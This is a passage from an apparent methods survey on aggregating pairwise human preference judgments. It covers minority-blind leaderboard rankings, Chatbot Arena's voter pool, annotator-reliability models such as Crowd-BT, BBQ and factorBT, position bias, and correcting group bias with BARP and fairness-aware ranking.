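### What a single ranking can hide from a minority

Even when the order is stable, it may serve some users badly. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six AI models, a to f. In it, 60% of users rank them from a (best) to f (worst), and the other 40% rank them in reverse. In every pair, the AI model the majority prefers wins 60% of the comparisons, so a BTL fit gives the majority's order. A user from the minority who tries the top three will find only the three they like least.

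Haghtalab and colleagues then construct a second population of ten equally large groups, with the same win shares for every pair and the same BTL ranking as the first. In this population, though, every user's favorite is a, b or c. Researchers need several comparisons from the same person to tell the two populations apart.

Their criterion for a fair ranking is local stability. The top k places are locally stable unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same outside AI model to every model in those places. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c. The BTL ranking therefore meets the criterion at k = 2, where the threshold is a half, but fails at k = 3, where it is a third. Moving f into the top three solves the problem because every user's favorite is either a or f, and both are then included.

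The researchers designed a ranking method that comes within a constant factor of this standard. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to k. The method also requires control over which pairs each user sees, so it can't be applied directly to an existing collection of votes.

The test used simulated users based on votes from Chatbot Arena, with 20 AI models and 20 types of user. When users stayed close to the typical ranking of their type, the BTL ranking failed the criterion at k = 4 and k = 5, while the new method passed at every k. However, each type represented a category of prompt, not a group of people, so a real user who asks for both code and poems belongs to several types. The simulation shows that BTL rankings can shut out a minority under plausible conditions, but not that Chatbot Arena's ranking does.

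### Who votes on the main public leaderboard

Voters on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, select themselves. According to Arena's *FAQ*, anyone can vote as often as they like, but votes count only if cast before the site reveals the AI models' names. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, which covers changes of method from July 2025 to October 2026, lists filters for repeated prompts and for users with statistically anomalous voting patterns. It lists no weighting by age, country or any other voter characteristic.

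Arena reweights its votes only to offset its practice of showing new and leading AI models more often. Its policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, says that the scores therefore remain unbiased whatever sampling probabilities Arena uses. This claim concerns how Arena chooses which models to compare, and it would hold even if all the voters came from the same demographic group.

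Arena fits a BTL model with additional terms. One set, which LMSYS (2024) introduced, adjusts for an answer's length and its use of headings, bold type and lists. In May 2026 Arena added two more for votes from converted one-to-one chats, including one for voters' tendency to favor the answer on the left. Since November 2025 it has also published an "Expert" ranking and eight occupational rankings, which group votes by prompt rather than by voter. The Expert ranking uses the 5.5% of prompts that look most like an expert's, whoever wrote them.

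The top scores are so close that the mix of voters could easily decide their order. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by a Chinese technology site, listed ten top text scores between 1492 and 1507 in early September. A 15-point gap gives the leader a 52% chance of beating the AI model in tenth place. That 2-percentage-point advantage over even odds is about as large as the typical change in win rate when Jha switched pools. Arena now shows a "rank spread" next to each rank, which gives the best and worst rank that the confidence intervals allow. The spread covers random error among the people who voted, but not the effect of attracting different voters.

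The French government runs a similar site for French speakers. The paper on it, *compar:IA* (2026), describes the site's BTL ranking as indicative because the ranking depends on who chooses to take part and what they ask.

Arena does not publish who its voters are, so outside researchers have grouped votes by the language of the prompt. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, split about 89,000 votes and found large differences between the groups. Grok-4, one of the top five AI models overall, came last of 52 in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The researchers conclude that the overall ranking mixes groups whose preferences are consistent within each group but conflict between groups.

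Their evidence for that is weaker than it looks. They report that opposite votes on the same pair cancel out 72% of all decisive votes, but this would also happen if every voter had the same 64% chance of choosing the better AI model. They also found that scores were about a hundred times as spread out within language groups as overall. If the overall range were 100 points, the range within a group would be about 10,000, implying odds of 10²⁵ to 1, which cannot reflect real preferences. The spread is probably due to a shortage of data. Their analysis includes groups with as few as 50 votes, or about two comparisons per AI model, and many AI models in such a group will have won or lost every time. Speakers of different languages may well disagree, since AI models differ in how well they write each language, but measuring how much they disagree would require larger groups or partial pooling.

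### Whose judgments should count?

A researcher who finds that groups disagree can reweight the results to match a population, publish a score for each group, keep the whole distribution of preferences, or rely on experts.

Reweighting makes sense when a decision affects everyone and allows only one outcome, such as which AI model a public service should offer. It replaces an accidental mix of annotators with one the researcher can defend. But the result is a single average, and in the population split 60 to 40 it would still put the minority's favorite last.

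Scoring each group separately avoids this and lets readers find the ranking that applies to them. But it requires much more data, and the researcher has to guess in advance which groups matter. Two people of the same age, ethnicity and party can still want different things from a chatbot.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses group results to choose a set of winners instead of a ranking. Its method assigns each AI model a probability so that a random draw does as well as possible in the group where it does worst. With Arena's votes split into four language groups, a standard version that ignored the groups chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new version divided the probability among four models and had a higher win rate in the worst-off group.

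Halpern and colleagues propose a way to preserve the distribution of annotators' preferences in training without defining any groups. They replace the single reward model with a weighted collection of them, which they call pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the total weight of the reward models that score an answer higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If 60% of annotators prefer a blunt answer to a gentle one, reward models with 60% of the weight should score the blunt answer higher. A single reward model puts all the weight on one of the two answers, as if every annotator preferred it.

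The collection of reward models can be small. If we could copy the preferences of 25 randomly chosen annotators, the share of them who prefer a given answer would typically be within 10 percentage points of the share in the whole population, however large that population is. Halpern and colleagues prove a similar result and show that reward models that represent extreme views can be removed with little loss. A developer can then train one chatbot per reward model and show users several answers, let them pick a chatbot, or choose a chatbot at random with probability proportional to its weight.

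Pairwise calibration treats every disagreement as a difference in preferences. If all annotators slightly prefer one answer but choose it only 60% of the time because they are careless, the collection will give 40% of its weight to the other answer. The collection will also reproduce a prejudice in proportion to the number of annotators who hold it.

Whether to prefer experts depends on what the annotators are judging. When doctors and other people disagree about which answer gives the correct dose of a medicine, the difference is mostly one of knowledge, and averaging the two groups makes the labels worse. But medical expertise is no reason to give someone's choice more weight when annotators are judging which answer is more pleasant to read. Many tasks mix the two questions by asking only which answer is better. Asking about accuracy and style separately would show where the groups disagree.

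The same distinction helps separate bias from differences of value, which could produce identical choices. Suppose older annotators prefer longer explanations. If the task is to choose the answer they would rather receive, this preference is legitimate, and an AI model for older users should give longer explanations. If the task is to choose the more accurate answer, and they choose the longer one even when it contains more errors, length has biased their judgment.

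As with individual annotators, researchers can't tell from the choices which of two disagreeing groups is fair, if either is. Reweighting the groups to match their census shares would only replace the annotators' average prejudice with the population's. Researchers who want to measure a quality of the speaker, such as friendliness, and not the audience's reaction therefore still have to deal with the bias, even if their pool is representative.

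## Can careless annotators and position effects be modelled?

Carelessness and a habit of choosing the item on the left are easier to correct than a prejudice that everyone shares, because they can be detected in the data. Careless annotators contradict the others more often, and annotators who favour the left change their answer when the same two items swap sides. Several extensions of the BTL model use these patterns to estimate each annotator's reliability or habits together with the scores.

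### Crowd-BT

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, which gives each annotator k a quality ηₖ between 0 and 1. With probability ηₖ the annotator reports the choice that the BTL model would produce, and otherwise reports the reverse:

P(k picks i over j) = ηₖ P(i beats j) + (1 − ηₖ) P(j beats i)

where the probabilities on the right are the usual BTL ones. If η is 0.9 and item i is 1 logit better, the annotator picks i in 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 26.9% = 68.5% of comparisons, instead of 73.1%.

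| η | Behavior | Better item wins, gap of 1 | Better item wins, gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follows the BTL model | 73.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.9 | Sometimes reports the reverse | 68.5% | 88.6% |
| 0.5 | Chooses at random | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | Always reports the reverse | 26.9% | 1.8% |

The formula multiplies the win probability's distance from 50% by 2η − 1. If η is 0.5, this factor is zero, so the annotator's choices don't affect the scores. If η is 0, each choice counts as a vote for the other item, which is the right correction for someone who misread the question and kept picking the less friendly speaker. If η is 0.9, a choice between two items with similar scores carries 64% as much information as one from a perfect annotator. Unexpected results in such an annotator's choices also distort the scores less. At a gap of 4 logits, a win by the lower-scored item has a probability of 11.4%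 instead of 1.8%, so the scores don't have to move as far to explain it.

To fit the model, a program first sets every η to 1 and finds the scores. It then estimates each annotator's η from how well their choices match those scores, refits the scores with the new values, and repeats both steps.

The starting point matters because inverting all the scores and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves every probability unchanged. We therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether most annotators are right or most are wrong, and starting from 1 assumes that most are right. Chen and colleagues simulated what happens when this assumption fails. In each simulation, ten annotators judged each of 400 pairs drawn from 100 items. The table shows the percentage of all pairs that the scores put in the correct order. For the last column, the researchers set each annotator's starting η using five pairs with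 known answers, often called gold pairs.

| Average η of the annotators | Plain BTL | Crowd-BT | Crowd-BT with gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.33 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

When most annotators were wrong, Crowd-BT did worse than plain BTL because it gave extra weight to those who agreed with the mistaken majority. It scored 11%, almost the reverse of the 90% it reached with gold pairs.

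The improvement was smaller with real annotators. On a crowdsourcing platform, 624 people compared 491 texts by how hard they were to read, making 12,728 comparisons. The texts had known reading levels from 1 to 12. Each at its best setting, Crowd-BT put 70% of the pairs in the right order and plain BTL 68%. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting gave 67%.

About half of the annotators had an estimated η close to 1, but these estimates must be rough because each person made only about 20 comparisons. If a perfect annotator would agree with the scores 75% of the time, the standard error of η after 20 comparisons is about 0.2.

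### Lapses of attention and weak judgment

BBQ, a Bayesian model that Aczel and colleagues published in October 2025, replaces Crowd-BT's reversed choice with a random one. An annotator of quality q follows the BTL model with probability q and otherwise picks either item with equal probability. This is the same as Crowd-BT with q = 2η − 1, except that q can't be negative. BBQ can therefore give contrary annotators' choices no weight, but it can't reverse them. Its likelihood also lacks Crowd-BT's symmetry, in which negating every score and replacing every η with 1 − η leaves the likelihood unchanged.

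BBQ's fitting algorithm weights each choice by the probability that the annotator was paying attention. Suppose an annotator has a q of 0.8 and compares two items whose current scores are 2 logits apart. Choosing the higher-scoring item gets a weight of 0.88, and choosing the lower-scoring one gets 0.49. The annotator's new q is the average of these weights, adjusted by a prior. Annotators who often contradict the current scores therefore have less influence on the next ones.

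Aczel and colleagues tested the model on comparisons of compressed images made by two groups of annotators, one screened for quality and one unscreened. The table shows how often the same item ranked first in the resampled data as in the full data.

| Annotators | BTL with a prior | Crowd-BT | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| Unscreened | 24.3% | 33.2% | 61.9% |
| Both | 75.1% | 85.3% | 99.3% |

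This measures stability rather than accuracy, and a method that lets the majority dominate will also give stable results. The one check on accuracy was whether each method ranked the reference image first, as it should. With only the unscreened annotators, BBQ was the only one of the three methods that did. Modelling reliability made little difference when the annotators had already been screened.

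A model can also represent each annotator's reliability as a number that multiplies the gap between the two scores. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) use a competence that ranges from −1 for someone who always reverses the order, through 0 for someone who clicks at random, to 1 for an ideal annotator. They report that their method outperformed existing ones on real and simulated data, especially when there were many spammers, who click without looking to get paid quickly.

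The two approaches model different kinds of error. An annotator with a competence of 0.78 and one with an η of 0.9 both pick the better item 68.5% of the time at a gap of 1 logit. At a gap of 4, the first is right 96% of the time and the second only 89%. Multiplying the gap therefore fits an annotator who can't see small differences but recognizes large ones. Crowd-BT and BBQ fit one who is occasionally distracted, since distraction affects easy comparisons as often as hard ones.

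Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, also multiply the gap, but for a pool of experts whose disagreements they wanted to preserve. Their MENTAT dataset tests AI models on decisions in psychiatry. For 57 deliberately ambiguous questions, eight clinicians rated each of five answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers turned every difference between two ratings into a comparison. In their model,

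log-odds that annotator a prefers i to j = offsetₐ + slopeₐ × (sᵢ − sⱼ)

The slope measures how sharply an annotator separates the answers. The researchers assumed that most differences between clinicians were legitimate, so they kept each slope between 0.5 and 2 and each offset between −3 and 3. At a gap of 1 logit, a slope of 0.5 gives a preference of 62% and a slope of 2 gives 88%, so no clinician could be modelled as choosing at random.

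With this model, the answer that the question's author considered best was always among the top three, while plain BTL sometimes ranked it fifth. This is not an independent test, because the question writers and the raters overlapped. The offset is also hard to interpret. It was positive for all eight clinicians, which Lamparth and colleagues attribute to a habit of favoring one answer over all the rest. But the formula adds the offset to whichever answer comes first in a pair, so its meaning depends on how the program orders the pairs. If the preferred answer always came first, the offset would be positive whatever the clinicians' habits were.

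None of these reliability numbers can represent a preference for, say, the left-hand item or young speakers. In Crowd-BT, two equally good items each win 50% of the time whatever η is, but an annotator with such a preference would choose one of them more often. A lower η only makes all of that person's choices count for less.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to choose the item shown in a certain place, such as the left. If it adds b to the log-odds of the left-hand item, then

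log-odds that i beats j, with i on the left = sᵢ − sⱼ + b

Suppose A is 1 logit better than B and b is 0.5.

| Where A appears | A's win share | Fitted gap (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | 82% | 1.50 |
| Always on the right | 62% | 0.50 |
| On either side at random | 72% | 0.94 |

Choosing the sides at random makes position bias help and hurt each item about equally often, so two equally good items each win half the time. The gaps between scores still shrink, here by 6%, because some choices depend on position.

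By chance, an item with 64 comparisons will typically appear on one side about 36 times instead of the expected 32, which shifts its score by 0.06 logits if b is 0.5. That shift is small compared with the usual standard error of 0.25, and a researcher can avoid it by showing each item equally often on both sides.

Researchers can also estimate the bias. In 1977 Davidson and Beaver added an order effect to the BTL model by multiplying the strength of the item presented first by a factor γ:

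P(i beats j, with i first) = γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ)

The logarithm of γ is the b in the earlier formula, so a b of 0.5 corresponds to a γ of 1.65. Besides meeting the usual conditions, the fit also requires items shown first to win as often in total as the model expects. In sports, the same term represents home advantage. The free software BradleyTerry2, described in *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), can fit it. A more recent extension, *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025), lets the order effect vary with the items' strength.

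Position bias can be separated from a speaker's friendliness because the same clip can appear on the left in one comparison and on the right in another. A bias towards young speakers can't be separated from their friendliness in this way, because a speaker's age is the same in every comparison.

A model with a single γ gives every annotator the same position bias. If some annotators favor the left and others the right, the average bias may be close to zero even though many choices depend on position. The model documented in *crowdkit.aggregation.pairwise.noisy_bt.NoisyBradleyTerry* (2023), from the crowdsourcing company Toloka, therefore estimates each annotator's skill and probability of choosing the left-hand item.

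AI models that judge pairs of answers have position bias too. *Who can we trust?* (2026) removes it by combining the results from both orders of each pair before fitting the scores. This is easy with an AI model because it can judge the same pair twice without remembering its first answer, whereas a person may remember and repeat it.

### Reactions to irrelevant features

Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*, combined the idea of occasional carelessness with that of a directional habit. In their model, factorBT, an annotator makes a careful choice with probability a and otherwise reacts to features that the researcher knows to be irrelevant:

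P(k picks i over j) = aₖ P(i beats j) + (1 − aₖ) / (1 + e^−rx)

If position is the only such feature, x is 1 when item i is on the left and −1 when it is on the right, and r measures how strongly the annotator favors the item on the left. With several features, such as position and background color, each feature has its own r and x, and the model adds up the products of r and x. Fitting the model estimates a and every r separately for each annotator.

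Suppose an annotator chooses carefully 70% of the time and has an r of 3, so they choose the left-hand item in 95% of their careless answers. A is again 1 logit better than B.

| | Annotator picks A | Chance that a choice of A was careful |
|---|---|---|
| A on the left | 80% | 64% |
| A on the right | 53% | 97% |

When this person picks the right-hand item, the choice is almost certainly genuine, and factorBT gives it nearly full weight. Crowd-BT would assign the same person an η of 0.85 and discount left-hand and right-hand choices equally. If someone always clicks on the left and the items are placed at random, Crowd-BT estimates an η of about 0.5 and discards all of that person's answers. Bugakova and colleagues make the same objection to an earlier method that removes all the answers of annotators with position bias, since they may be biased only when tired or confused.

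They tested factorBT on a version of the reading-difficulty data with 490 texts, 624 workers and 13,856 comparisons. They then added simulated spammers who always chose the first text, until there were as many spammers as real workers. Only factorBT's accuracy stayed stable. It was also the most accurate method without any simulated spammers, which suggests that the real workers had some position bias.

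The design of the data may have made the test especially hard for the other methods. The comparisons covered only 1,424 pairs, so about ten workers judged each one. If everyone saw a given pair in the same order, the left-clickers all voted for the same text. Randomizing the order for each worker would have made most of these votes cancel out.

In a second test, workers judged which of two pages of search results was more relevant. All the researchers worked at the search company Yandex, and the workers came from its crowdsourcing platform, so some workers might have recognized and favored Yandex's design. One dataset compared Google's first page with Yandex's fifth, so Google should have won. With added spammers who clicked on the left page, only factorBT and plain BTL always put Google ahead, and only factorBT gave steady results.

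The other dataset compared Yandex's first page with Google's results for a deliberately altered query, such as "Tom" instead of "Tom and Jerry", so Yandex should have won. Half of the added spammers always clicked on the left, and the other half always chose Yandex. Both factorBT and Crowd-BT ranked Yandex first throughout, but Crowd-BT was steadier, even though it doesn't model any biases. Bugakova and colleagues did not explain why. One possible reason is that the spammers who always chose Yandex were always right. Crowd-BT would have rated them as excellent annotators, while factorBT would have attributed their choices to the page design and ignored them.

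### Ranking without estimating reliability

Zhang and Chen's method looks for the order that agrees with the most choices, without estimating anything about individual annotators. Annotators who click at random only add noise, but those who tend to pick the worse item violate the method's assumption that everyone tends to pick the better one.

In one simulation, each of 10,000 annotators compared one pair from a set of 100 items and picked the better item with a probability drawn at random between 55% and 95%. The method put 2.3% of all pairs in the wrong order, and BTL 6.4%. When the choices followed the BTL model instead, BTL put 3.8% in the wrong order, and the method 6.5%. The first simulation put BTL at a disadvantage because the best item beat its closest rival as often, on average, as it beat the worst item, which seems unlikely for qualities such as friendliness.

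### When a different view looks like carelessness

Without gold pairs, whose correct answers are known, a reliability model has to estimate each annotator's reliability from their agreement with the others. In the study by Aczel and colleagues, the correlation between an annotator's estimated quality and agreement with the final ranking was 0.72 among the 62 unscreened annotators and 0.55 among the 50 screened ones. Relying on agreement works well if people disagree because some are careless, but it can give too little weight to annotators who see things differently.

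Suppose all speakers are equally friendly and 70% of annotators have a bias of 1 logit towards young speakers. When comparing a young speaker with an older one, these annotators pick the young speaker 73% of the time. The other 30% are fair, so they pick each speaker half the time, as someone clicking at random would. A reliability model can therefore give the biased annotators full weight and the fair ones none. The table shows the resulting gap between the age groups, and what happens if the other 30% are instead biased towards older speakers.

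| The other 30% of annotators | Gap with plain BTL | Gap with reliability weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Biased by 1 logit towards older speakers | 0.37 | 1.00 |

In both cases the scores now contain the majority's full bias. In the second case, Crowd-BT would even reverse the minority's choices and count them as votes for young speakers.

The effect is much weaker if annotators agree about most other things. Suppose that within each age group, half of the speakers are 2 logits friendlier than the other half, and everyone notices this. The fair annotators then agree with the majority often enough that BBQ estimates their quality at about 0.9, and the gap between the age groups rises only from 0.68 to about 0.74. Reliability weights are therefore most dangerous when the disputed feature decides a large share of the comparisons.

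Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, proved that when annotators differ in reliability and the model is correct, modeling reliability gives more precise scores than treating all annotators alike. They say this approach requires disagreement to reflect expertise and not personal preference. That is plausible in their example of couriers judging how hard a delivery route is, since the effort a route requires doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It is much less plausible for judgments of friendliness. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) likewise treats differences in preference between populations and differences in reliability between judges as separate problems. Bugakova and colleagues point out that people with minority tastes are neither spammers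 nor malicious.

Gold pairs can separate the two if their answers come from outside the crowd. Chen and colleagues suggest that researchers without experts could use pairs judged by more than ten annotators with at least 90% agreement. These pairs would catch annotators who click at random, but they would also penalize anyone who doesn't share a widespread prejudice.

Repeated pairs are safer because they compare each annotator's answers with their own earlier ones. A random clicker gives the same answer twice half the time. Someone who sees a gap of 2 logits does so 79% of the time, even if everyone else sees the gap in the opposite direction. The two items should swap sides the second time, so that someone who always clicks left gives opposite answers. The items should also be clearly different, because even careful annotators are inconsistent about close pairs.

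## Can bias towards groups of items be estimated and removed?

Repeating a pair with the clips swapped can expose random clicking and position bias, but not a bias towards young speakers, because the swap doesn't change which speaker is younger.

The comparisons contain most of what a correction needs. The bias cancels within each group, so the score gaps among young speakers and among older speakers are correct apart from random error. The choices also show how much more one annotator favors young speakers than another does. With two groups, the only missing number is the annotators' average bias, which is needed to work out how far apart the groups really are. As an earlier section proved, this number can't be estimated from the comparisons, so every correction has to get it from another source.

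### Using the differences between annotators

Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, presents a method called BARP (Bias-Aware Ranker from Pairwise comparisons), which first appeared in 2024. It gives each annotator a bias towards one of two groups, which shifts the log-odds in mixed pairs exactly as in the earlier section's formula. BARP estimates the biases together with the scores by maximizing

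log-likelihood = −Σ ln(1 + e^−z)

where z is the log-odds of the choice that the annotator actually made, and the sum covers every choice by every annotator. The fit alternates between the two sets of unknowns:

1. Set every score and every bias to 0.
2. Keep the biases fixed and move each score in proportion to its slope, which is the item's observed wins minus its expected wins.
3. Keep the scores fixed and move each annotator's bias in the same way. Its slope is the number of times this annotator picked the young speaker in mixed pairs, minus the expected number.
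4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the slopes are almost zero, or for at most 1,000 rounds.

The model estimates a positive bias for an annotator who picks young speakers more often than the scores predict, and it treats that person's choices of young speakers as weaker evidence of friendliness. This helps most when strongly biased annotators have judged some items more than others. In an earlier example, two equally friendly young speakers got scores 0.39 logits apart because different pools of annotators had judged them. BARP can remove such a gap if the annotators' other comparisons show how their biases differ.

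The method can handle several characteristics by giving each annotator a separate bias for each one. Ferrara recommends adding another bias for a combination, such as Black women, when experts expect annotators to be biased about that combination in particular. But estimating each additional bias requires data. If an annotator judges 130 pairs, half of them mixed, the standard error of their estimated bias is at least 0.25 logits.

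### How well BARP recovers known biases

Ferrara tested BARP on simulated data with 100 items, 70 of them in one group, and 50 annotators who each compared 100 random pairs. When the annotators' biases were spread evenly between −5 and 5, the mean squared error of the estimates was below 0.3, or a typical error of about half a logit. Assigning everyone a bias of 0 would have given a mean squared error of about 8.3, so BARP's estimates clearly captured differences between the annotators.

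This test provides little evidence about a shared bias, however, because the biases were centered on zero. The average of 50 such biases is usually within about 0.4 of zero, so a program that assumed an average of zero would also do well.

In a second test, the average bias rose step by step. The rankings from plain BTL, Crowd-BT and factorBT became less accurate as it rose, while BARP's accuracy hardly changed. The annotators did share a bias in this test, but the simulation drew both groups' true scores from the same distribution. If the groups are equal and the average bias favors one of them by 2 logits, each choice has the same probability as if the annotators were fair on average and that group were truly 2 logits better, so a method that gets one case right must get the other wrong.

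Neither BARP's formula nor its published algorithm fixes the average bias. The log-likelihood is equally high whether a gap between the groups counts as bias or as quality, so the result depends on where the program starts and how it moves. We can work out the split for a simple version that starts with zeros and takes small steps of the same relative size for scores and biases. In each step, the biases of all annotators together then change by the same total as the scores of all items in the favored group. If that group has n₁ of the n items and there are m annotators, the average bias ends up as

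n₁(n − n₁) / (nm)

times the remaining gap between the groups' average scores.

| Items | Items in one group | Annotators | Part of a shared gap that counts as bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 50 | 30% |
| 100 | 30 | 500 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 3 | 98% |

Hiring ten times as many annotators with the same biases would reduce the correction from 30% to 4%. Ferrara's program sets its steps differently, so its percentages will differ from these, but its percentages have no firmer basis in the data. Researchers who use BARP should therefore fix the average bias explicitly and justify the value.

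### Faces and law students

Ferrara also applied BARP to a public dataset in which 4,091 crowd workers compared 250,249 pairs of face photographs and picked the person who looked older. The estimated gender biases were roughly normally distributed, with an average close to zero. Workers with a high estimated bias towards seeing men as older more often picked a younger man over an older woman, while those with the opposite bias more often picked a younger woman over an older man. The estimated biases were unrelated to errors on pairs of the same gender.

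BARP did not use the true ages, so this pattern is some evidence that the individual biases are real. But the same choices produced both the estimates and the errors. Each worker judged only about 30 mixed pairs, and someone who picked a few extra men by chance would both appear biased and wrongly pick men more often. Estimating the biases from half of each worker's pairs and counting errors in the other half would avoid this problem. The paper also treats a bias of 1 as one year of apparent age, although the formula measures bias in logits.

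In the second application, Ferrara used three measures of 1,000 American law students in place of human annotators: admission test scores, undergraduate grades and first-year law grades. Each measure provided 10,000 pairwise comparisons, each won by the student with the higher value.

| | Admission test | Undergraduate grades | First-year grades | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated gender bias | 0.33 | −0.36 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
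| Estimated race bias | −1.53 | −0.73 | −1.79 | −1.35 |

Plain BTL ranked white students systematically higher than non-white students, and BARP ranked the two groups more similarly. Non-white students are about 1.06 logits further behind in first-year grades than in undergraduate grades, but the data don't show that the average of −1.35 is bias. Non-white students may have had worse schooling and learned less as a result, so the measures could accurately record an unjust difference. Ferrara acknowledges this difficulty and assumes that true skills do not differ systematically between groups.

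### Assuming that the groups are equal

If a researcher openly assumes that the groups' true average scores are equal, they can remove the bias by subtracting each group's average score from the scores of its members. This makes the groups' averages equal and leaves the differences within each group unchanged. This method requires group labels for the items but no record of who made each choice.

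Equalizing the groups' average scores removes the annotators' average bias from the gap between the groups, but it also removes any true difference. Suppose young speakers are truly 0.3 logits friendlier and the bias adds 0.5. The fitted gap is then 0.8, which is 0.5 too large, and setting it to 0 reduces the error by making the gap 0.3 too small. If the true difference were 0.7, the correction would increase the error from 0.5 to 0.7.

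Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking Recovery from Pairwise Comparisons*, test several ways to build this assumption into a ranking. They simulated 400 people in two groups of equal size with the same distribution of skill, and lowered the perceived scores of one group, which they call unprivileged. They set the bias so that a privileged person would win 75% of comparisons with an unprivileged one. In each of 500 rounds, they selected 80 people, paired them at random and simulated the choices with the BTL model.

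The researchers wanted to know whether a ranking is less accurate for one group than for the other. Their measure looks at every pair that contains at least one member of group G:

error for G = √[Σ (tᵢ − tⱼ)² over wrongly ordered pairs / Σ (tᵢ − tⱼ)² over all pairs]

where tᵢ and tⱼ are the true skills. The error is 0 if every pair is in the right order and 1 if every pair is reversed, and confusing two people with very different skills costs more than confusing two similar ones. Suppose an unprivileged person has a skill of 3 and two privileged people have skills of 2 and 0, and the ranking wrongly puts the person with a skill of 2 first. The unprivileged group's error is √(1/10) = 0.32, and the privileged group's is √(1/14) = 0.27.

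### What happened in the simulations

Without a group-based correction, the rankings put too many privileged people at the top. Of the methods that Ahnert and colleagues tested without further processing, Fairness-Aware PageRank had the lowest overall error. It adapts PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages that follows links at random and scores each page by how often it reaches that page. The adapted version uses comparisons in place of links and gives both groups the same total score. It overcorrected slightly, leaving too many unprivileged people at the top.

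Combining two other methods, GNNRank and FA\*IR, reduced overall error even further. GNNRank uses a neural network to produce a ranking, and FA\*IR then moves members of the unprivileged group up wherever too few of them appear among the top places. But the combination didn't remove the difference in accuracy between the groups when successful people had more chances to compete. FA\*IR also needs a target for the unprivileged group's share. The best results came from a target above 50%, although the group made up exactly half of the population. The researchers could tell which target worked best because they knew the simulated skills, but in a real study the skills would be unknown.

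Another method, EPIRA, swaps as few people as possible to make both groups about equally visible near the top of the ranking. It achieved this but did not make the ranking more accurate, so a ranking can give both groups similar visibility and still put the wrong individuals from each group at the top.

### Biased selection of candidates

Bias can also affect which items are compared. A website may show popular items more often, and students whose parents didn't go to college may not apply for a scholarship because they don't think they're good enough. Ahnert and colleagues therefore compared random selection with two alternatives.

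In the first, the program selected three times as many unprivileged as privileged people. Two simple ranking methods then put more of the unprivileged group near the top, but one of them, RankCentrality, had pushed members of that group towards both ends of the ranking. The apparent benefit also faded as the number of comparisons grew, and Ahnert and colleagues advise against relying on it. More comparisons for a group make its members' scores more precise but don't change how annotators perceive them.

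In the second, people with a high current rank were more likely to be selected again. Because of the bias, these were mostly privileged people. They took part in more comparisons, and the ranking became less accurate for the unprivileged group. Fairness-Aware PageRank kept this difference small.

Selection can also make the assumption of equal groups false among the people compared. Suppose true scores in both groups have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but members of one group apply only if they are better than average. These applicants have an average true score of 0.8. If annotators mark them down by 0.5, they still lead the other group by 0.3. Equalizing the averages would remove this lead, but the correct adjustment would add 0.5 to their scores.

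### When the assumption is false

The face photographs allow a test because the ages are known. *Fair Pairs* (Ahnert, Ferrara and Wagner, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used 6,123 photographs in which the women were younger on average than the men. Fairness-Aware PageRank produced larger errors than methods that ignored gender, both overall and for women in particular. Ahnert and colleagues attributed this partly to the method's assumption that both genders have the same age distribution.

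The 2026 version kept equal numbers of women and men of each age, which left 4,806 photographs and made the assumption true. Methods that ignored gender still put too many men at the older end of the ranking, which means workers judged women to be younger than men of the same age. The near-zero average bias that BARP estimated on the original dataset was therefore not evidence that workers were fair on average.

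Even with equal ages, Fairness-Aware PageRank had a larger error than the other methods, so the false assumption can't have been the only problem. Ahnert and colleagues point out that the bias was much weaker than in their simulations, which made it more apparent that the method was designed for a different task. FA\*IR could not handle so many photographs, so the combination with the lowest error in the simulations was not tested on human choices in this study. The researchers could make the groups equal only because they knew everyone's age, and someone who knows the ages can measure the bias directly.

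### Using items with known values

To do so, a researcher can fit

score = a + c × true value + b × g

to the items whose true values are known, where g is 1 for one group and 0 for the other. Here b is the average bias in logits, and c converts the true value into logits. Suppose each additional year of age raises a person's score by 0.1, and men score 0.3 higher than women of the same age. Men then look 3 years older than they are, relative to women. Subtracting 0.3 from every man's score removes the bias, including for men of unknown age, provided that the bias is about the same for them.

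The known values have to be accurate. The face dataset's creators acknowledged that many of its age and gender labels were wrong, so Ahnert and colleagues recalculated people's ages from actors' dates of birth and the years of the photographs. Random errors in the ages make c too small. If the women are younger on average, part of the real age difference then ends up in b and makes the bias look larger than it is.

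This approach suits qualities such as age, area or reading difficulty, but not friendliness, for which no true values exist.

### Using matched items

A researcher can measure bias without knowing the items' true values by showing the same item to different annotators as a member of different groups. Suppose annotators judge which of two written comments is friendlier, each shown next to a profile picture. Half the annotators see comment X with a young person's picture and comment Y with an older person's, and the other half see the pictures swapped.

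| Young person's picture | X's win share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Next to X | 67% | 0.7 |
| Next to Y | 43% | −0.3 |

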